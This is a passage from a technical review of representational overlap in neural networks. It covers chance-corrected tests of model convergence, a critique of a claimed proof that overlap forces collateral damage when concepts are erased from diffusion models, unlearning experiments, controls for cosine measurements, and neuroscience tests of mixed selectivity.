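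Mahner and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data didn't substantially change the agreement. They found no difference between models trained on ImageNet and models trained on a larger version of it, and seven CLIP models trained on different collections from the web also had similar scores.

But these collections are all large samples of the photographs that people put online, with much the same animals, food and vehicles in much the same settings, so swapping one for another hardly tests whether shared data cause shared structure. A smaller comparison changed the data more. Of four models that differed only in their training images, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. This suggests that the data matter a good deal, but the evidence is weak because there was only one faces-only model, and the test photographs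 and comparison models mostly concern everyday objects.

The study also can't show directly whether models share the same entanglement, because it tests only whether the same components recur. Two models could share the components for "dog" and "wolf" but differ in the angle between their directions for the two concepts. Mahner and colleagues add that their method can't recover features stored in superposition.

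### Convergence after correcting for chance

The best-known claim about agreement between models is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from images and another from text. If the hypothesis is right, models agree because they learn about the same world, so their shared structure is evidence for learning rather than for a geometry that would be the same whatever they had learned.

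High-dimensional geometry can nevertheless create an appearance of convergence, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show. A common measure of agreement, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models' full tables of similarities between inputs. It doesn't average zero for unrelated models. If two sets of n random vectors have the same effective dimension d_eff, their expected CKA is about

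d_eff / (n + d_eff).

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models would score about 0.09 if their effective dimension were 100, and 0.5 if it were 1,024. Larger models tend to be wider, so their scores can rise with size even if they have nothing in common. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and the best of 2,000 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 100.

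Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by randomly shuffling which input went with which activation in one model, so that its activation for a picture of a dog might be paired with the other model's activation for a caption about a bridge. Shuffling preserves the models' width and depth and the shape of any cone, but destroys the correspondence between the two models. They repeated the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and counted only agreement above a level that the shuffled data rarely exceeded.

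Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison, using 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. They say that the convergence largely disappears, although the remaining correlation could still reflect a weaker trend.

A local measure gave a different result. It counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Chance agreement is about 1% (10 out of 1,023), whatever the models' width, and the correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. Another measure, sensitive to the distances between nearby inputs, showed no agreement above chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how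 far apart they are.

Agreement on distances implies agreement on nearest neighbours, but not the reverse. For example, points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1 and 30, but very different distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges such criteria for agreement in a lattice from weaker to stronger, with the Platonic claim at the top and the neighbour counts cited to support it near the bottom.

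Agreement that survives shuffling can't be due to chance or to the number of dimensions, but it could come from related training data. Captions describe what is in the pictures, and people write about dogs and wolves in similar contexts for some of the same reasons that the animals look alike. Shuffling therefore doesn't show whether models would still agree if they had learned from unrelated data.

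These results concern similarities between inputs, and concept directions may behave differently. If concept directions follow the same pattern, an engineer could use one model to guess which concepts lie close together in another, but would still have to measure the size of each overlap in the second model.

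## A proof that overlap forces damage when a concept is erased

Wang and colleagues claim to have proved that overlap causes damage when an engineer erases a concept from a text-to-image diffusion model. These models turn random noise into a picture by removing some of the noise at each of about 50 steps, guided by the prompt. An engineer who erases "horse" wants the model to stop drawing horses but still draw everything else, including donkeys. With existing methods, the model tends either to draw horses again when a prompt hints at them without naming them, or to draw donkeys badly too. Wang and colleagues argue that no algorithm can avoid both failures when concepts overlap.

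Such a proof would help explain why overlap must lead to spillover, which step 4 of the argument from geometry leaves unexplained. The overlap here is between regions of activation space, not between directions.

### Regions and the entanglement coefficient

Cross-attention layers carry information from the prompt into the picture. Wang and colleagues take one such layer at one step and average its output over the picture, so each prompt gives a single activation vector. A concept's region again consists of the vectors from inputs that contain it, here prompts whose pictures show the concept, but without weighting by frequency. They then enlarge each region to include every point within a distance ρ of it. The entanglement coefficient of a target concept is

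κ = vol(T ∩ O) / vol(T),

where T is the target's enlarged region and O combines the enlarged regions of all other concepts. It is 0 if nothing else overlaps the target and 1 if other concepts cover it completely.

Nobody can compute these volumes directly, so the researchers use an estimate, κ̂. They collect 50 vectors each for the target, ten plausible relatives and three unrelated controls. A relative counts as a neighbour if the cosine distance between its average vector and the target's is below the 25th percentile of such distances in the group. κ̂ is the share of the target's vectors that lie near at least one neighbour's vector, where "near" means no farther apart than the median distance between two of the target's own vectors. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, κ̂ was 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

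The definition counts concepts as overlapping when they merely appear in the same picture, as well as when they are easily confused. A picture of a horse in a field belongs to the regions for horse, field and grass, so κ would be close to 1 for almost any concept if the list of other concepts were long enough. The estimate mostly avoids this problem because its prompts name one concept at a time. But "eye" scored 0.97 with eyeball, eyelid, iris and pupil as its neighbours, and an ordinary picture of an eye contains all four.

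### The bound and its proof

The theorem states that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

Here ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target after erasure. γ is the average distance by which erasure moves the activations for prompts about other concepts, with each concept counting equally. L is a smoothness constant, meaning that moving an activation changes the probability of drawing a concept by at most L times the distance moved. With κ = 0.8, ε = 0.05 and L = 0.174, γ must be at least 4.4. If κ is above zero, the target cannot be erased perfectly without moving the activations for other concepts.

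The proof has five steps:

1. A prompt in the horse region originally produced a horse with probability 1. After erasure the probability is at most ε, so it has fallen by at least 1 − ε.
2. By smoothness, the prompt's activation must have moved by at least Δ = (1 − ε)/L.
3. The same minimum applies throughout the horse's enlarged region.
4. At least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts have activations in that enlarged region.
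5. Those activations move by at least Δ, so the average over all prompts about other concepts is at least κΔ.

Wang and colleagues list minimum displacement as a separate assumption, but steps 1 and 2 derive it from smoothness. (Step 1 is slightly too strong, because a prompt enters the region if one sampled picture contains a horse, even if the next might not.)

### Does smoothness hold?

Wang and colleagues tested smoothness by comparing pairs of prompts in the unedited model, for example replacing "horse" with "stallion", "pony" or "castle". Across these pairs, the probability changed by at most 0.174 per unit of distance. If L is 0.174, reducing the chance of a horse to 5% requires moving horse activations by at least 5.5. Six erasure methods moved them by about 6 to 16, which is consistent with the prediction.

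But the proof assumes smoothness between the original model and the edited one, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. An edit that acted only after the measured step could replace every horse without changing the measured activation, and then no finite L would satisfy the assumption. They acknowledge that one layer doesn't determine the picture, and they treat L as a constant for the whole network. L could then be much larger than 0.174, and the bound correspondingly weaker.

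One of Wang and colleagues' methods, SEOT, may be a case of this. It alters the prompt's embedding, and it suppressed 98% of castles. They left it out of a set of displacement measurements because its effect didn't register at the layer they used, but those measurements concerned neighbouring concepts, and the effect on castle prompts may have been larger.

### From the target's region to other concepts

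Smoothness also undermines the rest of the proof. A prompt that only ever produces donkeys has a probability of 0 of producing a horse, while every prompt in the horse region has a probability of 1. The donkey prompt's activation must therefore lie at least 1/L from every point in the horse region. The original regions can overlap only where a prompt about another concept also produces a horse, and erasure is supposed to change what those prompts produce.

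Enlarging the regions can bring the donkey prompt inside, but then step 3 fails. Wang and colleagues extend the minimum displacement to the enlarged region "by continuity", but continuity doesn't limit how quickly the displacement can shrink. Smoothness does, because a prompt at distance r from the horse region originally had a horse probability of at least 1 − Lr, so erasure must move it by at least Δ − r. For the donkey prompt, r is at least 1/L, which is no smaller than Δ, so the prompt need not move.

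A one-dimensional example shows the gap. Suppose horse activations lie between 0 and 1, donkey activations lie between 2 and 3, and L is 1. With ρ = 0.6, the enlarged regions run from −0.6 to 1.6 and from 1.4 to 3.6. They overlap by 0.2, so κ is 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09. An engineer could move every horse activation down by 3, to a place where the model draws neither animal, and leave the donkey activations unchanged. Erasure would be perfect and γ would be zero, even though κ is above zero and generation is smooth.

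The proof rules out this example only through the premise in step 4, which Wang and colleagues introduce within the proof and call mass-volume regularity. The premise replaces a share of the target's volume with a share of other concepts' prompts. It can fail even when each concept's prompts spread roughly evenly over its region, which is when they say it holds. Suppose there are 100 other concepts, each with a region as large as the horse's. One covers 81% of the horse's region and the other 99 are far away, so κ is 0.81. If the prompts spread perfectly evenly, 81% of that one concept's prompts land in the overlap, which is only 0.81% of all the prompts. The minimum average displacement would then be 0.0081Δ, a hundredth of what the theorem claims.

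When STEREO, the most aggressive method, erased "horse", it moved neighbouring concepts by about 9.0 and unrelated ones by 2.1. Prompts that hinted at horses still produced them 7.5% of the time. If we use that rate for ε, with κ̂ = 0.81 and L = 0.174, the average displacement over all other concepts must be at least 4.3. To reach that average, about a third of those concepts would have to move as much as the horse's neighbours did. If most concepts behave like the unrelated ones, either step 4 fails or L is well above 0.174.

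### Displacement and damage

Even a valid bound on γ wouldn't bound the damage. Smoothness limits how much a picture can change when its activation moves, but it doesn't require the picture to change. The activation for a picture of a donkey could move to another point that produces an equally good donkey.

For example, Wang and colleagues erased "castle" with STEREO and with ESD, a less aggressive method. ESD moved neighbouring concepts further (128 against 76, on a scale that isn't comparable with the earlier figures), yet the model kept 83% of its ability to draw them after ESD and only 32% after STEREO. For "dog", the two methods moved the neighbours by similar amounts (235 for ESD and 257 for STEREO), but the model kept 93.5% of that ability after ESD and 1.8% after STEREO. ESD also suppressed only 75% of dogs, while STEREO suppressed 100%.

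The original model's activations may also be the wrong standard for judging damage. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) compares image classifiers after erasure with a model retrained without the deleted examples. An image generator retrained without horses might have very different activations for donkeys than the original model, and so a large γ, but still draw donkeys well.

### Thirteen methods and ten targets

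Even if the proof fails, the experiments can still show that overlap predicts damage. Wang and colleagues tested 13 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They gave each method an erasure score by generating pictures from prompts that name the target and measuring the percentage that a classifier doesn't label as the target. They also measured neighbour preservation, which is how often the classifier recognises pictures of neighbouring concepts after erasure, as a percentage of how often it recognises them in the original model's pictures.

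Averaged over the five main targets, no method scored both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on neighbour preservation. TRUST came close, with 94.2 on erasure and 76.4 on preservation, while STEREO scored 99.8 on erasure but only 18.0 on preservation. Twelve of the 13 methods scored above 85 on preserving unrelated concepts, so the damage fell mainly on neighbours. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), a benchmark of more than 100 concepts, also found that erasure harms visually similar and related concepts.

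The results for three methods show how damage varied with κ̂. Each cell gives neighbour preservation, followed by the erasure score in brackets.

| Target | κ̂ | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 (100) | 83.1 (100) | 83.0 (88) |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 (93) | 72.4 (100) | 87.4 (66) |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 (100) | 71.4 (97.5) | 81.1 (80) |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 (99.5) | 67.4 (99) | 58.0 (94.5) |
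| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 (100) | 63.1 (96) | 93.5 (75) |

For STEREO and AdvUnlearn, which erased nearly everything, preservation fell steadily as κ̂ rose. ESD doesn't show this trend, perhaps because its erasure varied so much. Wang and colleagues later added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car as targets. Across all ten targets, the rank correlation between κ̂ and STEREO's neighbour preservation is −0.81, so the relationship doesn't depend on castle alone. But when they averaged four methods over the five new targets, preservation fell only from 65.0 to 58.8, while κ̂ more than doubled from 0.37 to 0.83.

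They also put STEREO's measurements into the formula and solved for L. The values of L for the five main targets were all between 0.0032 and 0.0035, and they took this as support for the bound. However, they had measured κ̂ at one layer and displacement at another. With κ̂ from the same layer as the displacement, L ranges from 0.0015 for cat to 0.0050 for castle.

Much of the measured damage may have occurred simply because many of the neighbours were examples of the erased concept. The neighbours of "dog" were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, all of which are dogs. A model that never draws a dog can't draw a labrador, whatever its activations look like. The classifier gives each picture only one label, so a model could score well by drawing labradors but no pictures labelled "dog". But the theorem concerns whether a picture contains a dog, and by that standard STEREO's score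 of 1.8 is close to what successful erasure requires. Donkeys and zebras are a fairer test for "horse", but its neighbours also included mares, stallions and foals.

### The same concept in different models

The theorem takes κ as given, so even a sound version wouldn't show where the overlap came from. κ doesn't seem to depend only on the concepts, since κ̂ for castle was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.72 in SDXL, a later image generator. After ESD erased "castle" from SDXL, the scores were 91 for erasure and 85 for neighbour preservation. For "cat", with a κ̂ of 0.65, they were 99 and 91. Both targets passed the thresholds. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, no method had passed them on average, and the only individual targets to pass were castle and snake, which had the lowest κ̂.

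The overlap also varied between text encoders, which turn the prompt into vectors for the image generator. In the CLIP text embeddings that SDXL uses, κ̂ was 1 for nine of ten concepts and 0 for castle. In the T5 encoder of a third generator, FLUX, κ̂ was 0 for all five main targets because no concepts were close enough to count as neighbours. The closest ones were still sensible, such as puppy for dog, but they lay 1.6 to 3 times too far away, so a looser threshold might have revealed some overlap. Wang and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive and conclude only that the overlap depends on both the text encoder and the image network.

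Even within Stable Diffusion 1.4, castle's κ̂ ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 depending on the layer. It also fell from 0.77 at step 10 to 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on the ranking of concepts, which was fairly stable. The ranking at their chosen layer had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the rankings at the others. Their figures for castle's neighbours conflict. No single neighbour covered more than 12% of castle's vectors, yet they report that κ̂ stayed at 0.27 when a stricter threshold left only one neighbour.

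The estimate failed on FLUX's image network, which has no comparable cross-attention layer. A substitute measure gave values near 1 even for airplane and teapot, so Wang and colleagues consider the link between κ and damage untested there. In FLUX, ESD still damaged neighbours much more than unrelated concepts. Erasure scores for "dog" were similar in Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and FLUX (75, 77 and 78), but neighbour preservation was 93.5, 77.1 and 35.6. κ̂ for dog was also similar in the first two models (0.89 and 0.92), so overlap doesn't explain their difference in preservation. The versions of ESD also adjusted different weights, which may explain some of it.

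### Changing the method or the training

If geometry fixed the amount of damage, changing the erasure method could reduce damage only by weakening the erasure. Many methods work by making the model treat the erased concept as something else. Bui, Vu and colleagues varied that replacement in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025). Redirecting "English springer", a breed of dog, to an empty prompt damaged other breeds but few unrelated concepts. Redirecting it to a related breed, such as the Clumber spaniel, did less damage, and the same pattern held in all five groups of concepts they tested. Redirecting to a synonym did the least damage but also erased the least.

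Bui and colleagues also found damage that is hard to explain by overlap with the target concept. The original model drew bell cotes (small structures that house church bells) and oboes correctly only about 60% of the time. Drawings of both got worse whichever concept the researchers erased.

Newer methods can also improve both erasure and preservation at once. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), a new method removed Snoopy more thoroughly than an earlier one and changed pictures of all five other test concepts less. The earlier method therefore hadn't reached an unavoidable limit, and the failure of 13 methods doesn't establish where such a limit lies. It is still difficult to erase one concept while preserving closely related ones. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) gives the example of erasing Barack Obama while preserving Will Smith and says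 the problem "remains unsolved".

Dolgova and Stich prove a narrower link between overlap and damage. In linear regression, an engineer can delete an example by adjusting the weights to increase the error on it. Compared with retraining without that example, this adds error on another example roughly in proportion to the square of the dot product between the two examples' vectors. For vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.6 gives about 36% of the extra error at a cosine of 1. Retraining avoids this extra error by definition, so producing it requires both the overlap and this deletion method. In image classifiers, they reduced the damage by replacing random labels for the deleted images with predictions from a small model trained on similar images that they kept.

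Some loss is unavoidable even without overlap. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) considers removing all information about a concept, such as gender, from a set of vectors when different groups have no vectors in common. If there are eight equally likely vectors, four for each of two groups, each vector carries three bits of information. One bit identifies the group, and perfect erasure can keep at most the other two. The limit depends on how much information the vectors share with the concept, so a second concept that always accompanied the first in the data would also be erased.

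Engineers may also be able to reduce the overlap before they erase anything. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six language models of the same size and design on the same Wikipedia articles. For a varying share of the training steps, they let biology articles change only a small, fixed set of weights. The larger this share, the more separate the models' activations for biology were from those for other subjects. They then erased biology from each model to the same degree. Under two of three erasure methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the ordinarily trained one. Under the third, the loss was about three-quarters as large, but the margins of error overlapped.

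The amount of overlap therefore depended on how the models were trained, since all six had the same dimensions and data. It is less certain that reducing the overlap reduced the damage, because the training Wybitul and colleagues used may also have changed other properties of the models. Confining biology to a few weights might itself make it easier to remove. The training also separated biology from closely related subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, only about two-thirds as much as from other subjects.

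## Tests that would separate the possible sources

Researchers can test for the other sources of overlap by changing one thing at a time, as Wybitul and colleagues did with the training method, and remeasuring the cosine between the same two concepts after each change. Each source should produce a different pattern of results.

| Change | Dimensional | Architectural | Data | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
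| Widen the layer | Shrinks as 1/√d | Stays | Stays if it helps the task | Unpredictable |
| Use untrained weights | Same typical size | Stays | Absent | Absent |
| Retrain with a new seed | Same typical size, new value | Stays | Stays | Changes if the seed caused it |
| Swap the architecture, same data | Same typical size, new value | Changes | Stays | May change |
| Break the co-occurrence | Same typical size | Stays | Falls towards chance | No consistent change |
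| Use random concepts | Equally large | Usually equally large | Smaller | Smaller if specific to the pair |

Widening the layer should shrink dimensional overlap as 1/√d, where d is the number of units, so four times as many units should halve it. Architectural overlap, such as what a wide random ReLU layer adds, should stay about the same. Overlap from the data should remain if it helps the network with its task, though a network that only has to reproduce its inputs may lose it once it has enough units. Overlap from training could increase or decrease, because a wider network needs a new training run.

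In an untrained network, dimensional overlap should have its usual size, because random weights don't change the number of dimensions. Architectural overlap should also be present. Overlap from the data and from training should be absent, because the network hasn't been trained on any data. But random weights pass on any overlap in the inputs, so researchers should measure the same cosine in the raw pixels or word counts.

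With a new seed, dimensional overlap should keep its typical size but change at random for any given pair of concepts, so a pair's cosines should average close to zero over many seeds. Overlap caused by the seed should also differ between runs. Overlap from the architecture or the data should return at about the same value, because every run uses the same design and data. Overlap caused by the objective or optimiser will also return until the researcher changes those.

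Changing the architecture while keeping the width the same should leave the typical overlap from dimensionality unchanged. Overlap from the architecture should change if the new design lacks the component that produced it. Overlap from the data should remain, since both networks can learn which concepts occur together. Overlap from training may change, because the new design also requires a new training run.

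Researchers would break the co-occurrence by retraining the network on data in which the two concepts appear together only as often as chance predicts. If each appears in 10% of documents, they should appear together in 1%. Removing every joint appearance would create a negative correlation, which can also produce overlap. Dimensional overlap should keep its typical size and architectural overlap should remain, because the network's width and design are the same. Overlap from the data should fall towards chance, while overlap from training should vary only as much as it does between seeds.

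The last change keeps the network but replaces the concepts with arbitrary ones, such as random groups of inputs. If overlap comes from dimensionality, arbitrary concepts should overlap as much as real ones. The same should usually be true of overlap from the architecture, because a design that squeezes activations into a few dimensions affects every concept. Overlap that reflects co-occurrence should be smaller for arbitrary concepts, which have no systematic relationship in the data. Overlap from the training run should also be smaller if it is specific to a pair of concepts, such as hair and foliage in one image generator, but not if the run concentrated all activations in a few dimensions.

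### Building a fair control

Random directions are a fair control only if they resemble concept directions in everything except meaning. Directions drawn uniformly from the whole space match concept directions only in their number of dimensions. Compared with these random directions, a cosine of 0.3 between two concept directions in a layer with 4,096 dimensions is 19 standard deviations from zero. But if the activations vary equally along just 11 axes, cosines between random directions in the space those axes span have a standard deviation of 1/√11, or 0.30, and 34% of pairs have a cosine at least that far from zero.

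To allow for this, researchers can draw random directions with the same covariance as the activations. They record the activations for a large set of inputs, subtract the average and calculate the covariance matrix Σ. They then draw a list z of d independent numbers from a standard bell curve and compute

x = Σ^(1/2) z.

Scaling x to length 1 gives one random direction, and many pairs of them give the range of cosines to expect by chance.

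The effective dimension alone can't replace this simulation. If one axis carries 30% of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, the effective dimension is about 11, but only about 18% of random pairs have an absolute cosine of at least 0.3. With 11 axes of equal variance, the effective dimension is also 11, but 34% of pairs do.

Random directions matched to the activations' covariance, Σ, are a suitable control for concepts measured as the difference between two groups' average activations. If the groups are arbitrary, that difference has a covariance proportional to Σ. A linear probe fitted by least squares to arbitrary labels has weights with a covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹, so it needs a different control.

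Shuffling the labels works for both methods. The researcher keeps the activations, randomly reassigns the labels and computes the directions exactly as before. Each class should keep its size, because changing the sizes would give the wrong baseline. Suppose a researcher finds two concept directions by subtracting the average for the same neutral texts from each concept's average. If the three groups are equally large and contain only noise, the two directions have an expected cosine of about 0.5, because half of the noise in each comes from the neutral texts. With 20 texts per concept and 2,000 neutral ones, the expected cosine is about 0.01.

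If the labels for two concepts are correlated, the shuffle should keep each input's labels together. For example, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) compared probes for the correct answer with probes for the answer the model would give. In the middle layers, the average angle between the two sets of directions was 60 to 80 degrees, compared with about 88.7 degrees for random directions. But Llama 3.1 8B answered 57% of one set of four-option questions correctly, so the two sets of labels agreed much more often than chance. That agreement alone could reduce the angle, and shuffling the labels in pairs would show by how much.

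Testing many pairs requires a further correction. A hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs, and about 250 of these would pass an uncorrected 5% threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.00001. To pass, a pair must then have a cosine of about 0.07 if there are 4,096 equal dimensions, or 0.93 if there are 11.

A threshold that low requires at least 100,000 shuffles. A method that needs only a thousand is to record the largest overlap among all the pairs in each shuffle and count an overlap in the real data only if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. This also accounts for the dependence between pairs that share a concept.

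### How neuroscientists test for random mixing

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem with mixed selectivity, where a single neuron responds to several variables, such as what an animal sees and what it decides. They asked whether such neurons fall into categories or combine variables at random. *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making* (Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland, 2014) introduced a test for this, now called PAIRS (projection angle index of response similarity).

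The test represents each neuron by a vector of its responses under different conditions, usually reduced to a few dimensions. It then measures the angles between each neuron's vector and those of its nearest neighbours. If neurons fall into categories, these angles are smaller than random mixing would produce. As *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* defines it, the index is

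PAIRS = (θ_random − θ_data) / θ_random,

where θ_data is the median angle in the recordings and θ_random is the median in 10,000 simulated populations. If random mixing gives 20 degrees and the recordings give 14, the index is 0.3. An index of 0 is what random mixing predicts.

The original PAIRS test draws its simulated neurons from a distribution equally wide in all directions. If every neuron responds more strongly to movement than to reward, the real vectors lie closer to the movement axis, and the test can produce false evidence of categories. A later version, ePAIRS, gives the simulated neurons the same covariance as the real ones, as in the control for concept directions.

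Results differ between brain areas. Raposo and colleagues found no distinct groups of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats making decisions from sights and sounds. Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, used ePAIRS and did find such groups in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to evaluate choices. Each group matched one variable, such as the animal's confidence in its decision.

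*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* also found categories, with an index of 0.67 to 0.70 for 2,380 neurons. But it used the original kind of simulation on eight principal components, which normally have unequal variances, so the index may be high partly because of the shape of the distribution.

In the broadest survey, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings from 43 areas of the mouse cortex. They used a different measure of clustering but the same kind of covariance-matched simulation. After a Bonferroni correction, only the primary sensory areas for vision, hearing and touch were significantly more clustered than the simulated data. Some groups that looked like clear clusters in the visual area also appeared in the simulated data.

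The survey may have missed categories elsewhere, because it tested areas with as few as 50 usable neurons. In *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making*, Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues (2022) analyzed thousands of neurons from one part of the mouse frontal cortex, and ePAIRS rejected random mixing there. Largely separate groups of neurons represented what the mouse felt, which way it chose to lick and the licking itself. But the neurons that represented the choice also carried a signal that rose steadily as the mouse waited.

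PAIRS tests for entanglement in which one unit responds to several concepts, but it doesn't measure the cosine between concept directions. Yang and colleagues built a simulated population that kept the real population's nearly orthogonal directions for stimulus, choice and action but scrambled how much each neuron contributed to them. Directions can therefore be nearly orthogonal whether or not the neurons specialise.

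Finding random mixing also doesn't show that a shortage of dimensions caused it. Anne Churchland, one of the test's creators, told The Transmitter (*Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*) that a less structured brain is easier to organise because it doesn't need "precise targeting of axons". If that explains the mixing, the source would be closer to architecture than to a shortage of dimensions.

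Recording neurons before and after learning can separate such a default from what experience changes. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded from two monkeys as they learned which combinations of colour and shape predicted a reward. A blue square or a green diamond predicted one, but a blue diamond or a green square did not. At first, neurons responded to random mixtures of colour, shape and their combination. As the monkeys learned, the neurons became selective mainly for the combination that predicted the reward. The mixing was therefore present before the monkeys learned this task, and learning reduced it.

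### From a measured overlap to a verdict

An invented example shows how the tests work together. Suppose a small language model has 1,024 units per layer, and a researcher compares ten concepts in a middle layer. "Legal" and "formal" have the largest overlap of the 45 pairs, with a cosine of 0.34. The researcher used equal numbers of formal and informal texts on legal and other subjects, so the choice of examples didn't make the two concepts correlated. Further measurements give these results:

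| Measurement | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.34 |
| Shuffled labels | typically 0.10 in size |
| Untrained copies | 0.12 |
| Word counts of the same texts | 0.11 |
| Five new seeds | 0.31 to 0.36 |
| Twice the width | 0.33 |
| Different architecture | 0.30 |
| Co-occurrence reduced to chance | 0.15 |
| Same amount of rewriting in unrelated documents | 0.33 |

Uniformly random directions in 1,024 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.03. Shuffling the labels gives 0.10, which corresponds to an effective dimension of about 100. Shuffling is the fairer control, and the overlap of 0.34 stands out much less against it. The overlap still passes the corrected 5% threshold, because at least one of the 45 pairs reaches 0.34 in only 2% of the shuffles.

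If the overlap came entirely from high-dimensional geometry, doubling the width should have reduced the cosine to about 0.24, but the cosine barely changed. The new seeds and the different architecture also gave similar values. The untrained copies have some overlap, but the word counts have almost as much. Words such as "hereby" are both legal and formal, so the overlap in the untrained copies probably comes from the texts and not from the network's design.

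To break the co-occurrence, the researcher rewrote training documents so that legal ones were no more likely to be formal than others. This lowered the cosine by 0.19. Rewriting the same number of unrelated documents lowered it by only 0.01, so the effect wasn't due to rewriting in general. The remaining cosine of 0.15 is close to the overlap in the untrained copies.

More than half of the overlap comes from the training data, and most of the rest comes from vocabulary that the two concepts share. These shares are rough because cosines don't strictly add up. An engineer could reduce the overlap by changing the data but not by widening the layer. The researcher hasn't tested other training objectives, though, and one of them might produce less overlap from the same data. Testing whether the overlap causes spillover would require a steering experiment.

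### Interactions and costs

Real cases may be harder to settle because the sources can interact. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, superposition required sparse data, a ReLU and a shortage of dimensions, so removing any one of these would have removed it. Suppose two concepts have a cosine of 0.30 in a narrow network trained on data where they are correlated, but 0.02 if the network is wider, the data are uncorrelated, or both. Changing either the width or the data lowers the cosine by 0.28, and these two reductions add up to 0.56, more than the original 0.30. Researchers can detect such an interaction only by testing the combinations. Two settings each for width, architecture, data and objective give 16 combinations, or 80 training runs with five seeds per combination.

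Another weakness of comparing cosines between networks is that cosines depend on the coordinates each network uses. *Flag Varieties* (Xiao, Sui and Ruan, 2026) proves that the number of dimensions two subspaces share is the only fact about their relative position that every invertible change of coordinates preserves. Two different lines through the origin share no dimensions, whatever the angle between them. Two training runs could therefore produce different cosines but the same behaviour, as long as later layers compensate, so researchers should check whether spillover changes too.

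Of the six changes in the table of predictions, only untrained weights and random concepts require no training. The other four require training that costs too much to repeat many times for the largest language models. Researchers could train an existing model further on altered data, but it would start with the overlap it had already learned, so the original data could still be the cause if the overlap remained. Researchers could afford to run the full set of tests on small models, but the results may not apply to large ones.
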